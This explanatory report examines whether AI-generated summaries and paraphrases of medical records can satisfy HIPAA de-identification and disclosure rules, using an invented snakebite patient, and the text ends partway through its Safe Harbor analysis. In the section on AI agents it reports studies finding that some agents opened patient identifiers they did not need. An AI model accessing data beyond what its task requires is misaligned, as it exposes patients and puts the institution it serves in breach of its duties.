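# Whether AI-written summaries of medical records can meet health privacy standards

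## What health privacy rules protect and what changes when a record is reworded

Health privacy rules limit what hospitals, insurers and their contractors may do with information about patients. In the United States, the main ones are in the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) and the Privacy Rule that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) wrote under it. The rule restricts the use and disclosure of health information that identifies a particular person. The restriction ends once an organisation has processed the information so that it no longer identifies that person. Researchers and software developers rely heavily on this exception because it lets organisations share medical data without each patient's consent.

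For a long time, processing a medical record to protect privacy mostly meant deleting details, such as a column of names from a table or a date from a doctor's note. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can instead rewrite the record in different words. The new text may share no sentences with the original but still describe the patient closely enough for a neighbour to recognise her.

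### Who HIPAA binds and what counts as protected

HIPAA binds only some holders of medical information. The current regulation, eCFR's *§ 160.102 Applicability*, applies to three kinds of "covered entity": health plans, health care clearinghouses (firms that convert billing data from one format to another), and providers who send health information electronically in connection with standard transactions such as insurance claims. Many of the same duties apply to "business associates", contractors that handle patient information on a covered entity's behalf. A company that supplies a hospital with AI software is usually a business associate.

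They must protect "protected health information", or PHI. In its guidance on de-identification, HHS defines PHI as information about a person's past, present or future health, care or payment for care that either identifies the person or gives a reasonable basis to believe that someone could use it to identify them. A hospital bill is PHI, and so is a phone number listed with the fact that its owner attended a certain clinic. A phone book is not PHI because it contains names but no health data. A report that gives only the average age of a plan's members also falls outside the definition, even though someone calculated the average from individual records.

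The definition of protected health information (PHI) covers any form or medium, including speech, and does not depend on how the information is worded. A hospital that has an AI system condense a chart therefore has good reason to treat the summary as PHI until it has shown otherwise.

Consider an invented patient whose hospital record contains this line:

> Maria Lopez, 47, school bus driver from Marfa, Texas, admitted 3 March 2026 with a rattlesnake bite; has Fabry disease.

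Marfa is a small town in West Texas. Fabry disease is a rare inherited disorder that can damage the kidneys and heart. The name is a direct identifier, a detail that points to one person by itself. The age, job, town, date, snakebite and Fabry disease are quasi-identifiers, which don't name her but might identify her in combination. The distinction isn't strict. Many women in Texas are called Maria Lopez, but probably very few school bus drivers there have Fabry disease, so her job and diagnosis together may identify her more precisely than her name does.

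Details that are common on their own can be rare in combination. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) gives the example of a record containing a ZIP code (the US postal code), birth date, sex and race. The record described a Black woman with a ZIP code in Hampshire, Illinois, where two Black women lived according to census figures.

Under the Privacy Rule, information stops being PHI if it passes either of two tests. Safe Harbor requires the organisation to remove 18 kinds of identifier and to have no actual knowledge that what remains could identify the person. Expert Determination requires a qualified expert to find, and document, that the risk of an expected recipient identifying anyone is very small, even using other reasonably available information. HHS acknowledges that the risk of identification after either method is "very small" but "not zero", and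 adds that if an organisation works out whom a de-identified record describes, the record becomes PHI again.

### Voter lists, news stories and k-anonymity

An experiment with insurance records strongly influenced both tests. In the 1990s, the Massachusetts agency that bought health insurance for state employees gave researchers records on about 135,000 employees and their relatives, and sold the same records to industry. The agency had removed names but left birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student in computer science, bought the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars. It included the same three details, along with names and addresses. She looked for the state's governor, William Weld. Sweeney (2002) reports in *k-anonymity* that six people on the list had his birth date, three of them were men, and only one of those men lived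 in his ZIP code. Linkage is matching a de-identified record to outside information in this way, and re-identification is working out whose record it is.

The result reached Washington while officials were debating health privacy, and Sweeney, in *Only You, Your Doctor, and Many Others May Know*, credits it with a dramatic effect on the Privacy Rule's design. She reasoned that 365 birthdays, two sexes and about 78 years of life give 56,940 possible combinations, while the average ZIP code has about 25,000 people, so most residents should have a combination that no one else in their ZIP code shares. Using 1990 census data, she estimated that ZIP code, sex and full birth date would probably single out 87% of Americans, or 216 million of 248 million.

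That figure is widely repeated but may be too high. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, redid the calculation and got 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. Golle could not fully explain the gap without more detail about the earlier method, but suspected that it arose partly because the 1990 ZIP code data grouped ages into broad bands. Since Golle set out the data and formula for others to repeat, 61% is the safer number to rely on. The choice hardly matters for designing a privacy rule, because both figures are majorities and the same remedy works in either case. Golle found that replacing the full date of birth with the year reduces the share of people who are unique to 0.2%. Also cutting the ZIP code to three digits reduces it to about 0.04%, according to an estimate that HHS cites.

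Barth-Jones (2012) questions the Weld match in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*. The voter list held 54,805 people in a city of roughly 99,000, so another man with Weld's date of birth could have lived in the same ZIP code without being registered to vote. Using the later census count of 50-year-old men there, Barth-Jones estimated a 62% chance that Weld was the only one. News coverage made the match certain. Weld had collapsed on stage at a graduation ceremony in May 1996, local television showed it repeatedly, and newspapers reported the hospital, the tests and the diagnosis.

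Barth-Jones offers this as reassurance, since few patients are governors. It is less reassuring for records written in prose. Prose tends to keep the account of what happened to the patient, and local newspapers report on ordinary people too. Sweeney tested this with a file of 648,384 hospital stays in 2011, which Washington State sold without names for $50. She took newspaper reports of people in hospital, most of them about road accidents and assaults, and looked for the matching stays. For 35 of the 81 reports (43%), exactly one record matched, and an independent third party confirmed that every match was correct. HIPAA does not cover states when they collect such data, and this file included five-digit ZIP codes and the month of discharge, both of which Safe Harbor would have removed. The 43% is therefore not an estimate for HIPAA-compliant data. The experiment does show that details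 of an incident can identify a patient's record, much as a birth date can.

The defence that Sweeney proposed against linkage is k-anonymity. A table has this property if every combination of quasi-identifiers in it belongs to at least k records, so that anyone who links on those details finds k candidates and cannot choose between them. These seven rows come from her own example, in which an asterisk hides the last digit of the ZIP code:

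| Race | Birth year | Sex | ZIP code | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1965 | m | 0214* | short breath |
| Black | 1965 | m | 0214* | chest pain |
| Black | 1965 | f | 0213* | hypertension |
| Black | 1965 | f | 0213* | hypertension |
| White | 1964 | m | 0213* | chest pain |
| White | 1964 | m | 0213* | obesity |
| White | 1964 | m | 0213* | short breath |

The first four columns are the quasi-identifiers. The smallest group that shares all four values has two members, so k is 2. This protection is limited. Someone who knows that a Black woman born in 1965 is in the table cannot tell which of the two matching rows is hers, but still learns that she has hypertension because both rows list it.

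In practice, organisations ask for more than two. *K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations* (Weatherhead, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the US agency for Medicare and Medicaid forbids publishing any count from 1 to 10, and that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention suppresses counts below 16 in its cancer statistics.

All of this depends on knowing which columns an outsider could match. Sweeney states this as an assumption and warns that a data holder who guesses wrong will release data less anonymous than intended. With a table, the data holder can make a reasonable guess, because birth date and ZIP code appear in public lists and "Problem" usually doesn't. But the problem in Maria's record is a rattlesnake bite, which many people in Marfa may have heard about and could use to identify her.

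Prose has no columns, and any clause in it might let someone recognise the patient. Ford, Pillinger and colleagues (2025), in *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, give the example of a patient who lives on the 14th floor of a council block with a broken lift. They write that such details are more likely to appear in text than in structured data. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Paradox of De-identification* that Safe Harbor belongs to an era of "categorical tabular data" and misses identifying details in the rest of a note.

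That criticism is fair but limited. The Privacy Rule applies to prose as much as to tables, and the HHS guidance addresses free-text fields, so the tests clearly apply to written summaries. But there is no obvious way to count how many people fit a written summary. The risk also depends on who can read the text. Ford and colleagues judge the risk from de-identified notes to be very low when the notes stay inside a secure research environment, a conclusion that depends on the controls around the data as well as the editing.

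### Copying, redaction, paraphrase, summary and synthetic text

Software can do several things to a record that people tend to lump together as "anonymising" it.

Copying reproduces the words, identifiers included. Redaction finds the identifiers and takes them out, leaving everything else as the clinician wrote it. Early tools mostly relied on records with a known layout. Neamatullah, Douglass and colleagues (2008), in *Automated de-identification of free-text medical records*, built one for free-form nursing notes out of dictionaries and pattern-matching rules. A redaction tool can leave a bracketed placeholder where a name stood, which according to *TIDE 2.0* (2026) is what the makers of the hospital research database MIMIC did, or it can insert a realistic false name. The false name has the advantage that if the tool misses a real one, a reader cannot tell which is which. With placeholders,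 Maria's line might become:

> [NAME], 47, school bus driver from [TOWN], Texas, admitted [DATE] 2026 with a rattlesnake bite; has Fabry disease.

A paraphrase restates the record in new words:

> A school bus driver in her forties from a small West Texas town, who has Fabry disease, was treated for a snakebite in early spring.

A summary paraphrases a record and leaves out some details, and its effect on privacy depends almost entirely on which ones. A summary that kept only the bite and the treatment would reveal far less than one that kept the job and the rare disease. Synthetic text differs from a summary because it is supposed to describe an invented patient, made up by a model that has learned from real records. It can still describe a real person if the model has memorised their details. *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (2026) argues for testing such generators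 for leaks patient by patient, and notes that neither HIPAA nor European law prescribes a standard technical method for evaluating what they produce.

Set side by side, Maria's three texts reveal the following:

| Detail | Original | Redacted | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Maria Lopez | none | none |
| Sex | implied by the first name | none | female |
| Age | 47 | 47 | forties |
| Job | school bus driver | school bus driver | school bus driver |
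| Place | Marfa, Texas | Texas | small West Texas town |
| Time | 3 March 2026 | 2026 | early spring, no year |
| Event | rattlesnake bite | rattlesnake bite | snakebite |
| Other illness | Fabry disease | Fabry disease | Fabry disease |

The paraphrase is vaguer than the redacted line about age, year and type of snake, but it reveals more about place, season and sex. It narrows Texas to one corner of the state, adds the season, and discloses the patient's sex through a pronoun that is hard to avoid in English. Leaving out the pronoun, as the redacted line does, may offer little protection when the full note runs to pages, though. Jiang and colleagues trained a small language model on redacted notes from a New York hospital, and it recovered the patient's sex more than 99.7% of the time.

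The voter-list method would easily work on the original but not on the redacted line or the paraphrase, because neither contains a birth date or ZIP code. A search of local news might still identify the patient from either one. If a West Texas paper had reported that a school bus driver was bitten by a rattlesnake, a stranger could search for the story using the region, season and job from the paraphrase. The redacted line would give the job, exact age and year, but leave a much larger area to search. People in Marfa who had heard about the bite could recognise her from any of the three versions and learn that she has Fabry disease, which a newspaper would have had no reason to report.

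### What an AI agent adds

In the simplest arrangement, a hospital pastes a note into a language model and gets a summary back. The hospital chooses which text the model receives and has one output to check.

An AI agent is a system that uses such a model to carry out a task in several steps. According to *Agentic AI in medicine*, a review of 557 studies by Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), medical agents are distinctive because they break a task into parts, retrieve outside information, keep a memory between steps, run other software, revise their work and sometimes divide it among several agents. Most of the evidence so far comes from public benchmarks, simulations and old datasets, with little from working hospitals.

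Suppose a doctor asks an agent to prepare Maria's case for a poisons specialist. The agent might open her chart, retrieve earlier visits, reuse a note it saved last week, query a drug database and ask a second agent a question. Retrieval increases the number of facts that could end up in the summary. Memory can carry details from one task into another, and tool calls and messages send text to other systems before anyone has read the finished summary. The summary also does not reliably show which information the agent accessed. Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026), in *Accessed, never disclosed*, found that some agents opened patient identifiers they did not need and then left them out of the answer.

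Facts from separate messages between agents can also be combined to narrow down who the patient is, which a check of each message by itself would miss. *PrivMeSA* (2026) tests for this with an attacker model that reads everything sent to the specialist agents during one hospital visit and combines the facts it finds.

### Permission to use a summary, and whether it is still PHI

People who ask whether an AI summary is "HIPAA compliant" may be asking whether the hospital is allowed to make and use it, or whether the text is no longer PHI. These two questions often have different answers.

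Maria's hospital can have an AI system summarize her record for the doctor who takes over her care. *Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act Liability* explains that a covered entity may use protected health information (PHI) for treatment, payment and its own operations without explicit consent. An outside vendor must sign a business associate agreement before receiving the PHI. The summary is still PHI, but it doesn't need to be de-identified for this use, and it should include Maria's name for safety.

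The permission that covers Maria's treatment does not let the hospital give the same summary to a software company for training a commercial product. For that, the hospital needs her authorisation, another basis in the rule, or a text that has passed one of the two de-identification tests. *Feeding the Machine* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis, warns that data an organisation has masked or replaced with coded tokens may still be PHI unless it meets the de-identification standard. The same is true of a paraphrase, because rewording does not by itself satisfy either test.

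A vendor's signed agreement covers what the vendor may do with patient records, but it doesn't establish whether a reworded record has been de-identified. Removing names helps, but isn't enough. According to HHS, a business associate may de-identify PHI for a covered entity only as far as their agreement authorises. Once a text meets the de-identification standard, the Privacy Rule places no limit on who may receive it or what they may do with it. A hospital that wrongly decides Maria's paraphrase meets the standard could post it on a public website, believing that no rule applied.

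## Deciding which US rules apply to a given summary

Whether a hospital needs to de-identify a summary depends on the summary's purpose and recipient. Under the Privacy Rule (45 CFR 164.502(a)), a covered entity may not use or disclose PHI unless another provision permits or requires it. Most of those provisions cover one purpose, and some cover only certain recipients. A hospital can therefore lawfully email an account of Maria Lopez's snakebite to one person but commit a reportable breach by emailing it to another.

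Someone deciding about a particular summary can work through these questions:

1. Will it go to a provider who is treating the patient, or to the patient herself? Then it stays PHI and should carry her name.
2. Is it for payment or for running the hospital? Then it also stays PHI, but should contain only what the task needs.
3. Will an outside company handle the text on the hospital's behalf? Then the company must sign a business associate agreement first, whatever the purpose.
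4. Is it for research? Then the hospital needs the patient's authorisation, a waiver from a review board, or a limited data set.
5. Does no other permission fit, or will the hospital receive something of value for the text? Then it generally needs the patient's authorisation or a text that passes one of the two de-identification tests.
6. Did the software draw on psychotherapy notes or on records from a substance-use treatment programme? Then stricter rules apply on top of the earlier answers.

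### Treatment, payment and operations

Section 164.506 permits the use of PHI without consent for treatment, payment and "health care operations", which include quality reviews, staff training and audits.

The main limit on this permission is the minimum necessary standard in section 164.502(b), which requires a covered entity or business associate to make reasonable efforts to limit PHI to the minimum necessary for the purpose. The standard does not apply when a provider requests or receives PHI for treatment. Maria's hospital can therefore send a kidney specialist a full summary, with her name, her Fabry disease and anything else in the chart. This makes clinical sense because Fabry disease and rattlesnake venom can both damage the kidneys, and a summary trimmed for privacy might omit the most important fact. *New and Updated HIPAA Privacy Rule FAQs*, from the law firm Baker Donelson, describes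 HHS's answers to common questions, which also address disclosures for treatment to value-based care arrangements, in which providers' pay depends partly on patients' results.

The treatment exception covers disclosures and requests, but not a hospital's internal uses of PHI. For internal uses, section 164.514(d) requires the hospital to identify which staff need which categories of information and limit their access to those categories. It also prohibits using an entire medical record unless the hospital can specifically justify needing all of it. A hospital can adopt a policy that gives treating doctors the whole chart, but it would have more trouble justifying the same access for an agent that only writes appointment reminders.

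The definition of "use" in section 160.103 includes examining and analysing information, so an agent uses PHI when it reads a chart, even if nothing from the chart reaches the summary. Lee and colleagues observed agents opening identifiers they did not need. Those agents could therefore have put a hospital in breach of the standard even if their answers included none of those identifiers.

A single general-purpose summary won't suit every task. Suppose Maria's insurer is deciding whether to pay for her antivenom. It needs her name, member number, admission date, diagnosis and treatment. It probably doesn't need her job, unless she was bitten at work, or her Fabry disease, unless that affected her care. A summariser instructed to capture "the key facts" would probably include both. However, section 164.514(d) lets the hospital treat another covered entity's request as the minimum necessary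 when relying on it is reasonable, so if the insurer asks for the admission note, the hospital doesn't have to check whether every line is needed.

### Outside software companies and consumer chatbots

Section 164.502(e) requires a business associate agreement, and section 164.504(e) lists what it must contain. The agreement must define what the company may do with the PHI and forbid anything else. The company must also protect the information, report improper disclosures, and, if feasible, return or destroy the PHI when the contract ends.

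The company must bind its own subcontractors to the same restrictions. This matters more for agents than for older software. If Maria's agent sends her details to an outside drug database or another company's language model, the business that receives them will usually need an agreement too.

The agreement also determines whether the vendor may de-identify PHI, because section 164.502(a)(3) limits a business associate to the uses that its contract or the law allows. A vendor hired only to summarise charts therefore can't remove the identifiers and keep the results for itself, even if they would pass Expert Determination, because de-identifying PHI is itself a use of PHI. A hospital that doesn't want its vendor to do this should check the agreement for a clause permitting it. If the hospital agrees to it, the agreement should specify which de-identification test the vendor will apply and what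 it may do with the text afterwards.

Suppose a doctor on Maria's ward pastes her admission note into a personal account on a consumer chatbot and asks for a summary. The doctor's purpose is treatment, but the chatbot company is not a provider treating Maria and has no agreement with the hospital, so the disclosure breaks the rule however good the summary is. Deleting her name would not make it lawful. A setting that stops the company from training on the conversation reduces the possible harm but does not replace the agreement. The doctor could lawfully use the same language model through a service that the hospital has under contract.

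### Research and limited data sets

The Privacy Rule defines research in section 164.501 as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". A hospital that wants to give researchers summaries that are still PHI usually has three options. It can get each patient's written authorisation. It can ask an institutional review board or privacy board for a waiver under section 164.512(i), which the board may grant if the privacy risk is minimal and the researchers could not practicably do the work without the waiver and the PHI. Or it can prepare a limited data set.

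A limited data set is PHI without 16 kinds of direct identifier, including names, street addresses, phone numbers, email addresses and record numbers. Section 164.514(e) allows a covered entity to disclose one for research, public health or health care operations if the recipient signs a data use agreement. The agreement must state who may use the data and for what, and the recipient must promise not to identify the patients or contact them.

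The list is much more generous than Safe Harbor's. A limited data set can keep full dates, towns, ZIP codes and exact ages, and it has no catch-all category for other unique characteristics. For Maria's line, removing the name is enough:

> 47, school bus driver from Marfa, Texas, admitted 3 March 2026 with a rattlesnake bite; has Fabry disease.

Plenty of people in Marfa could work out who this is. The hospital may still send the summary to a university under a data use agreement, because the protection comes mainly from the recipient's promises. In a longer note, the hospital would also have to remove identifiers of her relatives, household members and employer, such as her daughter's name or her school district's. But it would not have to certify that nobody could recognise her. For research that depends on dates and places, a limited data set is often better than trying to fully anonymise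 the text, if the researchers don't need to publish the text or pass it on.

### Selling, licensing and training models

Section 164.502(a)(5) prohibits a covered entity or business associate from selling PHI without an authorisation from each patient, and the authorisation must disclose that the seller is being paid. When HHS issued this provision in 2013, it explained that a sale does not require a transfer of ownership, so licences and paid access also count. Payment does not have to be money, so a hospital that lets a software company keep its summaries in return for a discount may be selling PHI. Exceptions include disclosures for research where the hospital charges only the reasonable cost of preparing and sending the data. The prohibition also covers limited data sets, because they are still PHI.

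Section 164.508 requires an authorisation to include a specific description of the information, the names or types of the people who will disclose and receive it, the purpose, an expiry date or event, and the patient's signature. The form must also explain that the patient can revoke it and that the recipient may be able to pass the information on. In most cases the hospital can't make treatment conditional on signing. Collecting these forms from tens of thousands of past patients is rarely practical, so companies that want medical text for training prefer de-identified data.

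How the Privacy Rule treats model training depends on who is training the model and why, because the rule has no separate category for it. If Maria's hospital tunes a summariser on its own charts to improve its discharge letters, that can count as quality improvement, which is a health care operation. The definition of health care operations in section 164.501 excludes studies whose primary purpose is generalizable knowledge, so a project meant mainly to produce a published method is research and needs one of the research permissions. A vendor that trains a product to sell to other customers is doing neither for the hospital, so it needs authorisations or de-identified text.

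The rules are harder to apply when the work serves both the hospital and the vendor. For example, a vendor might tune a model for one hospital and then use the improved model for all its customers. The tuning may serve the hospital's operations, but the reuse serves the vendor. The Privacy Rule has no special provision for a model's learned parameters, so the parties should agree in the contract whether the vendor may reuse them, and check whether the model can reproduce its training data.

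### Psychotherapy notes and substance-use records

A therapist's private notes on a counselling session have stronger protection than the rest of the chart. Section 164.501 defines "psychotherapy notes" as notes that a mental health professional writes to document or analyse the conversation and keeps separate from the rest of the record. With a few exceptions, section 164.508(a)(2) requires the patient's authorisation to use or disclose them. The therapist who wrote them may use them for treatment without that authorisation, but another doctor at the same hospital generally may not.

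An agent with broad access could read the separate psychotherapy notes and put a line from them in a summary for the surgical team, which would be an unauthorised use. A tool that drafts notes from recorded sessions could save the therapist's reflections in the main chart, where they would no longer meet the definition of psychotherapy notes and would lose the extra protection. The definition also excludes any summary of the diagnosis, symptoms, treatment plan, prognosis or progress, so a short summary limited to those items is ordinary PHI, as long as the software did not have to read the protected notes to write it.

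Records from federally assisted programmes that treat addiction come under a separate regulation, Part 2 of Title 42. Bricker Graydon's *Updates to HIPAA Notice of Privacy Practices Required by February 16, 2026* notes that this regulation has historically had stricter consent rules than HIPAA and tighter limits on passing records on. HHS brought the two closer together in a rule that took effect on 16 April 2024 and required compliance by 16 February 2026, according to HIPAA Journal. A patient can now give one consent for all future treatment, payment and operations, and a hospital that receives records under that consent can mostly share them as HIPAA allows.

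The regulation still bars anyone from using the records in legal proceedings against the patient without the patient's specific consent or a court order. It does not require a hospital that received the records under the general consent to store them separately, so a summariser's input may include a line about addiction treatment with no label showing its source. If Maria had once attended such a programme, her snakebite summary could include that history and later reach a lawyer who has no right to use it. The safest fix is to label these records before the software processes them, because the finished summary may not show their source.

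### When a hospital discloses text it wrongly thought was de-identified

If the hospital posts Maria's paraphrase on a public website in the mistaken belief that it is de-identified, it has disclosed PHI without permission.

Section 164.402 treats an impermissible disclosure as a breach unless the organisation can demonstrate a low probability that someone has compromised the PHI. (There are narrow exceptions for some good-faith mistakes, mostly inside the organisation.) The risk assessment must consider at least four factors:

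- the nature and extent of the PHI, including how likely it is that someone could re-identify it;
- who received or used it;
- whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it;
- how far the organisation has reduced the risk since.

The likelihood of re-identification is close to what Expert Determination examines before release, but the hospital now bears the burden of proof for a text that has already left its control. It would struggle to meet that burden for Maria's paraphrase on a public website, because the paraphrase mentions an unusual event and a rare disease, anyone could have read it, and taking the page down does not delete the copies. The result could differ if the hospital had sent the paraphrase to one university researcher, who deleted it unread and confirmed this in writing.

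If the hospital can't show a low probability, it must notify each affected patient without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering the breach. Under section 164.408, it must also tell HHS within that period if 500 or more people are affected, or in an annual report if there are fewer. If more than 500 residents of one state are affected, the hospital must also notify news media there. Under section 164.410, a vendor responsible for a breach must notify the hospital within 60 days. The 60 days start when the organisation knew of the breach, or would have known with reasonable diligence.

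A hospital that releases supposedly anonymous summaries should keep a secure list linking each one to its source record. The list lets the hospital notify the right patients if its anonymization method turns out to be faulty, which would be hard if it had destroyed the list in an attempt to protect privacy.

### What the November 2026 amendments change

HHS published amendments to the Privacy Rule on 19 November 2026 (91 Fed. Reg. 74848). They take effect on 19 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's auditors. Organisations must comply by 19 July 2027, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026). *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026) reports that there is extra time to revise some business associate agreements.

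The most important change for summaries is probably a new permission in section 164.506(c)(6). Gayed (2026) writes in *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records* that it lets covered entities disclose PHI without authorisation to social services agencies, community organisations and home-based care providers to coordinate an individual's care. If Maria can't drive while she recovers, the hospital could send a short summary to a charity that takes patients to appointments.

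The permission to disclose does not by itself remove the minimum necessary standard. The charity needs to know when Maria's appointments are and whether she can climb into a van, but it does not need to know her Fabry diagnosis. HHS's 2021 *Proposed Modifications to the HIPAA Privacy Rule* included an exception for coordinating an individual's care, but only where a health plan or provider was using, requesting or receiving the PHI. The exception would not have covered a transport charity. A proposal is also not binding, so a hospital that wants to rely on the exception to send an insurer an untrimmed summary should first confirm that section 164.502(b)(2) has been amended to include it.

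Under the amendments, a hospital will also have 15 calendar days to answer a patient's request for records, down from 30, with one possible extension. Health Data Management's *New HIPAA rule strengthens patients' access through personal health apps* (2026) explains that the right of access now expressly includes delivery to a personal health app when the hospital can produce the information in that form. Gayed adds that the hospital can't charge for access through such an app.

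The right of access covers a provider's medical records and other records it uses to make decisions about patients, so Maria can normally request an AI summary that her doctors save in her chart and rely on. But Section 164.524 has long allowed a hospital to provide a summary in place of the records only if the patient agrees in advance to both the summary and any fee for it. A hospital that automatically sent patients an AI summary instead of the notes they had asked for would not meet this condition. Gayed notes that fees for agreed summaries remain lawful under the new rule.

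The amendments very probably don't change the de-identification rules. The 2021 proposal contained no changes to the two tests and no provisions on generative AI, and a federal agency generally can't adopt a requirement without first giving the public a fair chance to comment on it. The aims GAO attributes to HHS also concern access, care coordination and unnecessary burdens. A paraphrase that fails the tests in December 2026 should therefore still fail them after the compliance date.

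### Where HIPAA stops and other law begins

HIPAA protects information held by the organisations it binds. If Maria has her records sent to an app she chooses, the hospital's copy is still PHI, but HIPAA doesn't govern what the app's developer does with its copy. The same can happen when a hospital sends a summary to a charity or, with her authorisation, to a software company.

Which rules apply depends largely on whom the app serves. Health Data Management reports that the new rule distinguishes apps used primarily by or for the individual from products that act for a health care organisation. If a hospital hires a company to run the hospital's patient app, the company is a business associate and HIPAA still applies. One developer may offer both kinds of service, so its name alone isn't enough to determine which rules apply.

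Outside HIPAA, the main federal regulator is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against companies for unfair or deceptive practices, such as breaking a promise to keep health data private. Its Health Breach Notification Rule (16 CFR Part 318) requires vendors of personal health records to notify users and the FTC after a breach, which includes unauthorised sharing by the company itself. The FTC first enforced the rule in 2023, against GoodRx, a prescription discount service that had shared users' health information with advertising companies. GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million.

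It is less clear how the rule applies if Maria pastes her discharge summary into a general-purpose chatbot. The FTC defines a personal health record as an electronic record that can draw on multiple sources and is managed mainly for the individual. An app that downloads charts from several hospitals fits that definition, but a single summary in a chat window may not. If it doesn't, Maria would have to rely on the company's promises, the general ban on unfair and deceptive practices, and state law for protection.

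State laws vary widely. Washington's My Health My Data Act requires companies to get consent before they collect or share health data beyond what their service needs, and a separate signed authorisation before they sell it. In Maria's state, Chapter 181 of the Texas Health and Safety Code defines "covered entity" much more broadly than HIPAA does. The definition includes businesses that collect, analyse or store PHI, so the chapter may bind an app developer that HIPAA does not cover. The chapter also restricts attempts to re-identify people without their consent.

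Hospitals may also have duties under state law, because HIPAA leaves stricter state privacy laws in force. Texas Dentists for Medicaid Reform's *Final HIPAA Privacy Rule affects dental practices' records access requirements* (2026) states that dental practices must follow such laws as well as the November amendments. A summary that HIPAA permits may still need the patient's consent under state law, particularly if it covers a subject that some states regulate separately, such as HIV or genetic testing.

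### Maria's summary, purpose by purpose

These are the federal duties for each use of Maria's summary, assuming that the software did not draw on psychotherapy notes or substance-use programme records:

| Purpose and recipient | Main duty | What the text can contain |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment by a kidney specialist | No authorisation; minimum necessary does not apply to the disclosure | Her name and full clinical history |
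| Payment for antivenom by her insurer | Minimum necessary | Name, member number, date, bite and treatment; normally not her job or Fabry disease |
| Hospital review of treatment delays | Minimum necessary and limits on staff access | Times and treatments, usually without her name |
| Summarising by a vendor for the hospital | Business associate agreement, plus the duties for the underlying purpose | Whatever that purpose allows |
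| Summarising in a doctor's personal chatbot account | No permission without an agreement; breach assessment if it happens | No PHI |
| University study of snakebites | Authorisation, board waiver, or limited data set with a data use agreement | In a limited data set: age, job, Marfa, 3 March 2026, bite and Fabry disease, but no name |
| Training a vendor's commercial product | Authorisation, disclosing any payment to the hospital, or de-identification that the vendor's agreement permits | What the authorisation describes, or text that passes either test |
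| Transport from a charity, from 19 January 2027 | New care-coordination permission; minimum necessary | Name, appointment times and mobility needs |
| Delivery to Maria's own health app | Right of access; FTC and state law govern the app's copy | The records she requests, with a summary in their place only if she agrees |

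## Checking a summary against the Safe Harbor list of identifiers

The hospital has to de-identify Maria Lopez's summary before a software company can use it in a commercial product, unless she has authorised that use. Safe Harbor is usually the easier test, because a hospital can apply it without a statistical expert. To meet it, the hospital must remove the 18 kinds of identifier and have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify the patient.

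HHS's *Guidance on De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012) is the main official explanation of both conditions. The department last reviewed it in February 2025. It doesn't discuss software that rewrites records, but most of its answers still apply to a summary. Some need interpretation.

### The 18 categories in prose

The current regulation, in eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, covers identifiers of the patient and also of her relatives, employers and household members. This table gives all 18 categories, each with an invented example that would make a summary of Maria's record fail:

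| Category | Example that would fail |
|---|---|
| Names | "Ms Lopez", "M.L.", "her daughter Ana" |
| Places smaller than a state | "Marfa", "Presidio County" |
| Dates more exact than a year, and ages over 89 | "in March", "lives with her 94-year-old grandmother" |
| Telephone numbers | her son's number as an emergency contact |
| Fax numbers | her employer's fax number |
| Email addresses | her address in a copied message |
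| Social Security numbers | the last four digits |
| Medical record numbers | the chart number from the page header |
| Health plan beneficiary numbers | her insurance member number |
| Account numbers | her hospital billing account |
| Certificate and licence numbers | her commercial driving licence number |
| Vehicle identifiers | the number plate of her bus |
| Device identifiers | the serial number of an implant |
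| Web addresses | a link to a fundraising page for her treatment |
| IP addresses | the address her computer used for a video appointment |
| Biometric identifiers | a fingerprint or voice recording attached to the summary |
| Full-face photographs | a picture from her chart |
| Any other unique number, characteristic or code | her record number in a clinical trial |

Twelve of these categories are numbers or electronic addresses. A summary seldom needs them, and software can find many of them by their format. Names, places, dates and the final catch-all category cause more trouble in prose.

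Parts of an identifier count too. HHS gives the examples of a patient's initials and the last four digits of a Social Security number, so shortening "Maria Lopez" to "M.L." still leaves an identifier in the summary. Doctors' names can stay, because the rule doesn't require a hospital to remove the names of its staff. "Fabry" can stay as well, since it names a disease in Maria's record, but a tool might mistakenly delete it because it was also a German doctor's surname.

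Ages up to 89 are also allowed, so the hospital doesn't need to change 47 to "forties". It must put everyone over 89 into a single category of 90 or older and remove anything that implies a more exact age. In HHS's example, a hospital treated a patient in 2010 who was born in 1910, so the released record should give the year of birth as "on or before 1920". A summary that mentions a patient's recent hundredth birthday would fail.

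The catch-all affects how a hospital labels released summaries so that it can use a secure list to match them to their source records. The label must not come from information about the patient. "ML-0303" would fail because it contains Maria's initials and admission date. A random number is acceptable if the hospital keeps the matching list to itself and uses the number for nothing else. HHS also warns against codes made by running an identifier through a hash function without a secret key. A hash function is a formula that turns text into a fixed-length string of characters. A recipient could run likely names through the same formula and see which one produces the matching code.

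According to HHS, the hospital must remove a listed identifier "if it is recognizable as an identifier", whether it appears in a labelled field or in the middle of a sentence. Clinical notes contain many fragments that may not meet this condition. HHS gives the example of "5/97", which could be a date or a ratio. In another HHS example, an intake note contains the stand-alone words "Newark, NJ". The hospital may leave them in because they might refer to the patient's home, a previous doctor or a car accident.

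An AI summary may lose the benefit of this exception. A language model will often put "Newark, NJ" into a sentence, and may write "a patient from Newark". The summary now presents Newark as the patient's home, so the hospital must remove it. The summary may be wrong, but the hospital can't safely assume that.

### Maria's paraphrase, phrase by phrase

The paraphrase of Maria's record reads:

> A school bus driver in her forties from a small West Texas town, who has Fabry disease, was treated for a snakebite in early spring.

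"In her forties" passes. Her age is below 90, and sex isn't on the list, so the pronoun can stay.

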